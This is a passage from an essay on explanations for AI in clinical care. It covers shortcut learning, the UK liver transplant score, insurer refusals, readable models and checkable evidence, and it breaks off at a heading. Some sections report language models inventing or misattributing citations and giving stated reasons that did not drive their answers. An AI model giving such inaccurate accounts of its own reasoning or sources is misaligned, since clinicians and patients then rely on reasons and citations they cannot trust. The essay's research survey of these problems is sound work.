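Some advice doesn't require the doctor to combine anything. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers showed them explanations of the same alert from two different methods. In one scenario, the first method's leading factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the second method's factors matched it. The clinicians weren't much concerned by the mismatch, provided the alerts were accurate. That is reasonable for an alert meant to send someone to the bedside, where they will take new measurements anyway. But every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews provide little evidence of how clinicians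 would use conflicting explanations to decide whether to ignore a false one.

### Right answers for reasons that don't last

The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective came from a 1990s project to decide which patients could safely stay at home. The most accurate program was a neural network, and nobody could see what it had learned. Another program produced readable rules from the same records, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues recalled in 2015 that the team feared the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that no readable rule had exposed, so they decided it was too risky to use on patients.

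More testing on stored records would not have helped, because any hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care has records that match the prediction. The model could have passed tests at many such hospitals.

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on something that accompanies the disease in its training data but has no lasting connection with it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's institution more than 99.9% of the time, helped by features such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The institution alone was therefore a good guide to the diagnosis. The pneumonia network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the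 disease above a random patient without it) was 0.93 on images from the two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third.

Researchers still find the same behaviour in newer networks. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks did better than chance, even though knees don't show what people eat, because the images contained traces of the clinic, the X-ray machine and the patient's sex and race.

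An implausible pattern also affected patients on the UK's liver transplant waiting list. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many of the available livers. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Whenever a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to predict how long that patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

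The formulas predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who had no cancer. Patients with cancer therefore rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and NHS Blood and Transplant revised it in 2022. The developers had fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups may also have differed in age or general health. The formulas are ordinary survival regressions, which many statisticians wouldn't call AI, and a specialist could read every coefficient. But reading them did not reveal the problem, which, according to Narayanan and colleagues, becomes visible only when someone runs the formulas on simulated patients.

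The usual reply is that developers should handle these problems. A doctor can't correct for a metal marker on an X-ray. A doctor might notice an absurd claim about asthma, but it is much safer for a developer to remove the pattern once than to rely on thousands of busy doctors to each spot it.

The reply seems right about bedside doctors, but "developers" is too narrow. Hospital staff know when their laboratory changes its routine, and the developer may not. Outside specialists can also find faults, if they have access. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the liver score's odd results to argue for algorithms whose basis clinicians and patients can understand. A committee also monitors the score. After it discussed one factor in the non-cancer formulas, whether the patient was already in hospital, officials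 set that factor to zero in May 2023 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*), which they could do because they knew exactly which term to change.

### Values inside a recommendation

A model needs a criterion to rank treatments. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options for cancer patients. She argued that if such a program ranks by length of survival, it puts that goal ahead of whatever the patient cares about, and the doctor may present the top-ranked treatment as simply the best one.

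Suppose treatment A gives a patient an average of 24 months of life, and treatment B gives 18 months with far fewer side effects. A program that ranks treatments by survival puts A first. But if the patient thinks a month on A is worth 60% of a month in good health and a month on B is worth 90%, then A is worth 14.4 months in good health and B is worth 16.2. The program's explanation for recommending A might cite the patient's tumour type and kidney function. Those facts may have affected the survival estimates, but the explanation leaves out the decision to rank by survival, which put A first.

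Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall that giving advice is different from making a decision, and that a doctor and patient remain free to choose B. That is true, but they can adjust for how the program ranks the options only if they know how it does so. A better reply is that they can learn this without a separate rationale for each patient. If a program always ranks by survival, the developer can say so once, on the screen. McDougall's remedy was for designers to let the patient's values change the ranking.

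Disclosure is harder when nobody chose the goal. A program that learns to recommend treatments from past doctors' choices will also learn those doctors' preferences between survival and comfort, and its developer may not know what they were. The developer could investigate by changing the patient's stated wishes, keeping the medical facts the same, and checking whether the recommendation changes. As an alternative, Hildt describes an experimental model of moral decision-making that represents ethical concepts explicitly alongside medical measurements. Critics can at least see which values its designers included.

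The liver score contains one value judgement that its designers discussed openly. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the health service considered: giving livers to the patients most likely to die without one, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra life. The charity points out that each goal would lead to a different choice of patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains that a working group recommended the third goal in 2014, after looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration.

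The score also contains a judgement that is much easier to miss. It counts only the first five years. These invented patients show the effect:

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life in the next five, without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Expected years of life in the next five, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Gain that the score counts | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The older patient gets the liver. The younger one might live another thirty years with a transplant, but the score counts only the first five. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

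The cap also weakens the working group's chosen goal. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the predicted survival with a new liver is nearly the same for everyone, about 4.5 years. Patients differ mostly in how soon they would die without one, so a scheme that officials describe as maximising benefit works much like one that ranks by need.

A faithful rationale for the 30-year-old's score might be "Your age and blood tests suggest that you can survive for some time without a transplant." That would be true, but it would not tell her why she ranks below the older patient. To understand that, she needs to know what the designers decided to count. They also decided not to count suffering on the waiting list. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, asks for quality of life to be counted and quotes a patient whose constant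 itching made sleep and work almost impossible.

### Disputing a refusal

Patients who don't get what they asked for also need reasons so that they know what to dispute. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to an institution's rules need enough information to speak up for themselves. They need to know how to get a better result, and how to recognise a mistake or an unfair rule and hold someone responsible for it. A false rationale makes both harder. If an official had told the 30-year-old that her blood tests were the problem, she might have spent months repeating them.

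Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) apply a similar idea to AI diagnosis. They argue that patients should be able to contest how a system uses their data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how it divides the work with clinicians. A hospital could supply most of this information without tracing how the system produced a particular result. So a right to contest a diagnosis is less demanding than a right to a faithful rationale, but it still requires much more than a score.

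Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, tried to dispute her place on the liver transplant list. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023. She discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. The health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team, and by trying it she saw how badly the score treated people her age.

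Meredith needed to change the formula's inputs and watch the result, which she could do as soon as somebody gave her a calculator. She didn't need an account of its inner workings. Hildt uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret, because people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, or because they are too complex for anyone to follow. Techniques for explaining neural networks address only the complexity. Meredith's difficulty was mostly that nobody had explained a published method to the people it affected.

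Defenders of the liver scheme can fairly cite *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, in which Allen, Taylor and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant didn't suffer. Longer monitoring is less favourable. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and allocation moved from regional to national at the same time as the new score was introduced, so it is hard to say how much the score itself achieved.

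Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Meredith objects that the predictions behind that gap count only five years. Her objection would hold even if they were perfectly calibrated, so validating them wouldn't resolve it.

A formal review of the scheme has since accepted much of the criticism. PSC Support, a charity that represents people with a disease that scars the bile ducts, responded to the review's draft report in September 2025. In that response, *NLOS*, it welcomes the recommendations to create an appeals process, provide a tool that calculates the score and stop using age without adjustment. It adds that an appeals process can't work unless patients can see and understand their scores. Officials were still examining the recommendations' effects in November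 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

### When an insurer refuses to pay

American health insurers often require approval before they pay for care, and some use software to help decide. In November 2023 two patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest of them, over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The families say the company used those estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

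Suppose an insurer tells a family that it will stop paying for a nursing home because their mother can walk 15 metres with a frame. Her physiotherapist writes back that she falls when she tries. If the real reason was an estimate that patients like her go home after 14 days, the letter about falls doesn't address it. The family would have done better to explain how she differs from those patients.

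A doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system used simple sorting, not AI. But a doctor can't weigh an individual patient's record in 1.2 seconds, whatever reason the letter gives for the refusal.

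Several US rules now cover such refusals:

- Employer health plans must give the specific reason for a refusal. If they relied on an internal rule or guideline, they must provide it or offer a free copy.
- Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, must consider each patient's circumstances. Medicare's administrators told them in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't be the only basis for ending care after a hospital stay. A physician or other qualified professional must review a medical refusal.
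- A federal rule from January 2024 set 2026 as the date from which these plans and several other kinds must give a specific reason when they refuse prior approval.
- California has required since January 2025 that a licensed clinician make any refusal on medical grounds, and that AI tools not rely solely on group data. Texas went further in September 2025 and barred automated systems from making such refusals even in part.

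Most of these rules control who makes the decision or require the insurer to state a reason. The rule for employer plans comes closest to requiring the actual reason, because the plan must disclose what it relied on. Even under that rule, a patient can't easily check whether the insurer has disclosed everything.

A fresh decision may matter more to patients than an explanation of the old one, but few refusals are appealed. A new reviewer can look at the mother's record and approve her care without learning what nH Predict estimated. In 2023 Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly reversed about 82% of the prior approval refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, according to the health policy organisation KFF, but only about 12% of refusals led to an appeal. Most people rely on the first letter to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, so a convincing false reason can stop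 them from appealing. A fresh decision also helps only one patient at a time, and doesn't show that the same faulty estimate affected thousands of others.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks hospitals should use models that people can read, rather than try to explain opaque ones afterwards. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that an after-the-fact explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because one that always matched the model exactly could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

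Rudin helped develop 2HELPS2B, a readable score that estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures from recordings of their brain activity. Five findings count for one point each and a sixth counts for two. A patient with no points has a 5% risk, which rises to 12% with one point, 27% with two and 50% with three. These points are the actual reasons for the estimate, so a doctor can see whether a previous seizure has been counted and correct the total if the record is wrong. The doctor still has to judge how much a finding outside the score overlaps with the findings in it.

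Caruana and colleagues' work on pneumonia shows that a readable model can be much less accurate, but that better methods can narrow the gap. In the original project, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the logistic regression that the team considered safe enough to use. By 2015 the researchers had built a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few curves for pairs of factors. On a pneumonia dataset its AUC was also about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, which is much less readable. Doctors could see the curve for asthma and remove it.

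Other evidence suggests that simple models often lose little accuracy on data in tables. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. They found no average difference in AUC across the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Rudin's explanation is that many models can usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. However, methods have improved since 2019, and an average difference of zero doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy for a particular disease.

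Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. If an opaque model finds 90% of cases and a readable one finds 88% with the same number of false alarms, the readable model misses 200 more patients in every 10,000 who have the disease. Rudin proposes a more modest rule than her title suggests. She would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. She also suggests that sellers of opaque models be required to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which would at least show a hospital how much accuracy it gains by buying the opaque one.

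Her proposal is harder to apply to images and free text. Researchers have built more readable image models, including some that compare parts of a new scan with parts of earlier scans, but a points score can't read a mammogram or discuss an unusual illness with a patient. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee that people will understand a decision, as the liver score shows.

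## The case that checkable evidence matters more than faithful reasons

The third view rests on the idea that an argument can be good whatever produced it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene's compounds behave. On this view, doctors should treat an AI system's advice the same way. If the rationale points to something on the scan, in the record or in a guideline, the doctor can check that evidence and doesn't need to know how the system arrived at the advice.

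### An explanation as a way to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, software reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the software or solve the maze. If the software draws the path, the user can check it in seconds, and how the software found it is irrelevant.

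A good check can make a person and an AI system more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose the system is right a fraction a of the time, the person working alone is right a fraction h of the time, and the explanation always lets the person tell whether the system's answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the other cases unaided, so together they are right

a + (1 − a) × h

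of the time. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is 80% accurate gets help from a system that is only 10% accurate, and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. On the emergency cases where Microsoft's system scored 80% and physicians 47%, the formula gives 89%. That is optimistic, because no real check is perfect and doctors probably do worse than usual on the cases the system gets wrong. But a reliable check removes the main danger of review, which is that the doctor overrules correct advice.

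Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Most of the other 24 used explanations that described the AI's process, usually by showing which features had influenced it. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Only one of the comparisons, on treating sepsis, was medical.

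Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still help somebody else check it. Fok and Weld make an exception for debugging and auditing, where a faithful explanation can show whether a model will work on new cases.

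A variation on the maze shows why this is harder in medicine. Suppose the maze has three exits and the software identifies one as the nearest. A path to that exit doesn't prove the claim, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that users would benefit only if the software drew the shortest path to each exit. Most treatment advice also involves a comparison. "Give drug A" means that A is better for this patient than B or nothing, and a doctor can't check that from evidence about A alone.

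### Two experiments with chest X-rays

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Some X-rays came with the AI's diagnosis alone, some with the diagnosis and a heat map, and some with the diagnosis and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that disease. The researchers call this last method two-factor retrieval, because the system has to find the right examples and the doctor has to see that the patient's X-ray matches them. They chose cases so that the AI was right two-thirds of the time.

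| What the physician saw | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI help | 45% | 24% |

The examples may have helped slightly when the AI was right, but each of those figures has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no visible difference. These were hard cases, which physicians mostly got wrong without help. The design may also share the weakness of a single path in the maze with three exits, because four pictures of the suggested disease don't show the doctor what the alternatives look like.

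Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured whether people look back at the image. They asked 56 people with clinical training, nearly half of them medical students, to judge whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and 18 of the 24 recommendations were correct. Half the participants could open an evidence card that listed where to look and which signs to look for, such as blunting of the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card gave no second diagnosis, confidence score or heat map.

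The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so there was no model reasoning for the card to report. The card could only lead people to look at the X-ray again, and it seems to have done that. When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the image 8.5 times per X-ray on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the image for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3, but the share of their time spent on the image didn't change because they took longer overall.

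It is much less clear whether the extra looking helped. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Han and colleagues don't count this as evidence of better diagnosis, and someone guessing in a yes-or-no task would reject about half. The groups also differed, as 15 of the 28 participants with the card were medical students, compared with 11 of the 28 without it. Each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the six with wrong advice may have been harder to read, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the extra checking was a response to the error itself.

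### Whether citations support the claims

The evidence a language model gives is often a citation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three things a reader needs to know about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation.

Models that cite from memory often give references that don't support their answers. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told it to cite papers by their number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 15% of the 577 papers it cited were relevant. Another 79% were real but from unrelated fields, and the rest didn't exist. A doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have missed most of the bad citations. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched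 or beat senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedic exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references, including some for correct answers.

Giving a model documents to work from helps, but the reported figures can overstate how well those documents support its claims. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that draws each claim from a database of facts linked to papers, and all 203 papers it cited were relevant. They report 99% agreement between claims and sources in a sample of 200, but that figure counts every claim that the paper's abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims, and the others were just on the same topic. Web search doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Kevin Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web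 search lacked support in the sources it cited.

Even an accurate citation can leave a doctor searching through a 100-page guideline, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. The models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. The best model, GPT-5-mini, supplied quotations that fully supported 78% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. In one answer, Claude advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not the week.

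Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections the model already had. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. Many claims therefore had a basis that the doctor couldn't see without opening the guideline. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can still be wrong or unsafe, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

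Doctors can also misjudge whether a source supports a claim. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, compared with only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. The experiment required physicians to rate every source, so those who found support for a wrong answer did so after looking at the evidence.

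### A true reason that wasn't the cause

A citation can pass all of these checks without having influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document to cite for it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal workings of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and the process behind this could run separately from the one that produced the answer. Supporters of checkable evidence can accept all this, because the reader can still rely on the document if it says that Berlin is the capital.

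That reply works less well for a decision about treatment. Suppose a 76-year-old man takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. A language model reads his record and advises his doctor to stop the drug because he had a stomach bleed in 2023 that needed a transfusion, and a past bleed makes another more likely. The doctor checks the endoscopy report, the transfusion record and the relevant passage in the guideline, and finds that every claim is true.

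But the model's advice depends on a different line in the notes, not on the bleed. That line, "brain surgery Thursday, stop blood thinners", was pasted there by a clerk from another patient's record. If an engineer deletes it, the model advises continuing the drug. If the engineer restores it and deletes the mention of the bleed, the model still advises stopping the drug but gives a different reason.

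The doctor's checks couldn't reveal this, because they tested only what the model had written. Comparing that text with the record can expose a false statement but not an omission.

That wouldn't matter in the maze, because a path to the exit works whatever the rest of the maze looks like. A valid proof also stays valid when someone learns a new fact. But new facts can defeat a clinical argument even if every earlier statement remains true. "He has bled before, so stop the drug" is reasonable until the doctor learns that the bleed came from an ulcer that has since healed, or that the patient has already had two strokes.

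Suppose apixaban lowers this man's yearly risk of a stroke from 8% to 3% and raises his yearly risk of a major bleed from 3% to 5%, accounting for his bleed in 2023. Among 100 men like him, stopping the drug would prevent two major bleeds a year and cause five strokes. Unless he thinks a bleed is far worse than a stroke, the advice to stop is wrong, even though the reason for it is true.

A supporter of the third view can answer that the doctor accepted too little evidence. Advice to stop the drug depends on a comparison, just as calling an exit the nearest does, so the rationale should have given the risks of stopping as well as the risks of continuing. With both sets of figures, the doctor would have seen that the advice didn't follow, even without finding the pasted line. That is a good answer, but it requires the doctor to assess the whole decision, which is much more work than confirming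 the model's statements.

AI advice also often leaves out recommendations, such as a test the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI recommendations on cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists, and counted harm from missing advice as well as from bad advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). All six models in *IatroBench* (2026) also scored worse for harm by omission than for harm by commission. A missing recommendation is different from a missing cause like the pasted line, but a doctor who checks the model's answer sentence by sentence will find neither.

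### When an independent look would catch it

The doctor could instead assess the man's case from the record, ideally before reading the advice, since people who see an AI's answer early tend to stay close to it. The doctor would then conclude that the man should continue apixaban, see that the advice differs, and reject it. That protects the patient even if nobody finds the pasted line. The hospital still needs to find it, because the same thing could happen with other patients' records.

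Checking the record independently can also keep a doctor from rejecting good advice that comes with a poor reason. Suppose the line about surgery does belong to this man. The model is now right that he should stop apixaban, but the only reason it gives is still the bleed. If a doctor checks only the bleed, sees that the ulcer has healed and overrules the advice, the man will go into brain surgery on an anticoagulant. The doctor would find the operation by reading the whole record. Fok and Weld warn that people can reject a correct answer because the explanation for it is wrong.

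The method works badly when the decision is close. If stopping apixaban would cause two strokes and prevent two bleeds, a careful doctor could reasonably choose either option and would probably accept whatever the model advised, so the pasted line would have determined the choice. That does this man little harm, because the two options are about equally good for him. It matters much more if the hidden influence is something like a patient's race or type of insurance. Every decision would look defensible, while one group of patients consistently got less treatment. Somebody would have to compare many cases or test the model directly to discover the pattern.

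An independent look also requires a doctor who could have made the decision alone, using the original record. A summary by the same model can't replace that record, because it may leave out the same facts. Developers are working on answers that cite specific sentences in a patient's notes, the task set in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*. Such citations would help the doctor find the bleed more quickly, but they wouldn't show the doctor a line that the model used and didn't cite.

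### Claims that are hard or impossible to check

Time is the most ordinary obstacle to checking evidence. In *Med-V1* (2026), GPT-5's answers to medical questions averaged 19 to 36 cited claims, depending on the citation style. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing a reference that gives only an author and a year takes two to five minutes. At two minutes each, 19 such references would take 38 minutes. Exact quotations would cut that considerably, but clinicians would not have time in most appointments to read a long record from the beginning.

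AI systems can detect some patterns that people can't see. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported a neural network that could identify many patients with atrial fibrillation from an ECG that showed a normal rhythm. A cardiologist sees nothing wrong in the same ECG, and highlighting part of it wouldn't help. The doctor can still test the conclusion by having the patient wear a heart monitor for a few weeks. When no such test exists, or when the decision can't wait for it, the doctor has no way to check the conclusion.

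Scores with hundreds of inputs are also hard to check. Fok and Weld note that a large model's numerical weights may describe it faithfully and still be useless for verifying an answer. Suppose a score uses 300 inputs and displays the five most important, which together account for 20% of the result. A doctor who confirms that all five are correct has checked the inputs to only a fifth of the calculation, and still doesn't know whether the model gives them the right weight.

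A probability can't be verified from one patient's outcome. The 12% risk for the woman with chest pain could be right whether or not she is having a heart attack, so testing it requires the outcomes of many similar patients.

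## Whether models' stated reasons are their actual reasons

When a doctor can't check a claim against the patient or the record, it matters more whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that nobody can tell this by reading the reasons. Researchers therefore change the model's input and see how that affects its answer.

The man taking apixaban can illustrate the main methods. A researcher could delete the bleed, which the model cited, and see whether the advice changes. They could add a line such as "the consultant wants to stop apixaban" and see whether the advice follows it and whether the rationale mentions it. Or they could remove each fact in the record in turn, cited or not, and compare how much each removal changes the advice with how often the rationale mentions that fact. Only this last method is likely to find the pasted line about brain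 surgery, because the rationale never cited it and the researcher wouldn't have known to look for it.

### Removing a fact that the model cited

Afolabi and colleagues used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to answer in at most five steps, and each step had to include a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed:

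causal density = average over questions of (steps whose removal changed the answer / steps the model gave)

A model scores 0.2 on a question if it gives five steps and only one of them changes its answer when removed. All three models averaged about 0.1, so removing a step did not change the answer roughly nine times out of ten. Accuracy started between 86% and 92% and fell by only one to five percentage points.

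Afolabi and colleagues also compared how often a removal spoiled a correct answer with how often it corrected a wrong one. The correction rate was higher for every model, by 28 percentage points for ChatGPT, and they took this as likely evidence that the stated reasons weren't driving the answers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers. Removals still spoiled slightly more of ChatGPT's answers than they corrected, so its overall accuracy fell. For the other two models, chance could explain the difference between the rates.

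### Evidence that overlaps

The 10% figure is also ambiguous. Suppose a model diagnoses meningitis by giving one point each for fever, headache, stiff neck, confusion and sensitivity to light, and requires three points. A patient has all five signs, and the rationale lists all five. The rationale is completely faithful, because the model used every sign it cited. But if a researcher removes any one sign, the patient still has four points and the diagnosis stands, so the causal density is zero.

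Jiang and colleagues object in their review that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question. Exam questions probably make the problem worse, because they often include several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. There can be similar redundancy inside a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the "Hydra effect", in which researchers block one route to an answer and another route takes over.

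The objection applies more to some results than to others. If removing a fact reliably changes the answer, the model was relying on that fact, unless the removal made the question hard to understand. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the fact. Removal tests are therefore much better at showing that a model used a stated reason than at showing that it didn't.

Researchers could remove facts in combination. Five facts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, which is few enough to test. But 20 facts have more than a million combinations, and a hospital record contains far more than 20 facts.

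### Do correct answers have worse reasons?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, most of them smaller than the leading commercial ones. They used three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- The Explanation Stability Index shows whether the reasoning stays similar when researchers ask the same question ten times. A program converts each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index is the average similarity across all 45 pairs.
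- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal changes the answer. A model that cites five concepts, three of which prove necessary, scores 0.6.
- The Perturbation Stability Score shows whether the answer survives when another model rewords the question three times without changing the medical facts.

Only 23% of the cited concepts changed the answer when the researchers removed them. The average faithfulness score was lower for correct answers (0.21) than for incorrect ones (0.40). Bolla and colleagues call this the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, then justify them in plausible clinical language.

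Overlapping evidence could produce the same pattern without any shortcuts. When a patient has all five signs, removing any one of them doesn't change the meningitis model's diagnosis, so its rationale scores 0. A patient with exactly three signs is borderline, and removing any one changes the diagnosis, so the rationale scores 1. The model is more likely to be right about the patient with five signs. Both rationales are completely faithful, but the one for the easier case gets the lower score. Bolla and colleagues also found lower scores on easy questions, and they acknowledge that clues left in the text can distort the measure.

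Randomness is a further problem, because answers sometimes change when nobody removes anything. Bolla and colleagues' repeated questions show how often:

| Model | Repeats that gave a different answer, with nothing removed | Removals of a cited concept that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
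| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

The repeats used a setting that allows some randomness. If the removal test used the same setting, removing a cited concept changed OpenBioLLM's answers barely more than asking again did. Models' answers probably also vary more on questions they get wrong, which would raise the faithfulness scores of incorrect answers. The study found that less consistent answers had higher faithfulness scores, which fits this explanation.

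One of the paper's examples shows how hard the score is to interpret. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Its five reasons included DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, and the researchers counted both as causal because the answer changed when they were removed. But both are conclusions, and the printed summary of the case mentions neither, so it's unclear what the researchers removed.

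The paradox therefore remains unproved. The study gives better evidence that a model's cited reasons change from run to run. Two runs of the same model on the same question shared on average only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, although the answers usually agreed. Some of this difference may be different wording for the same idea, but a doctor who asks again might still get a noticeably different list of reasons for the same advice.

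### Comparing stated influence with actual influence

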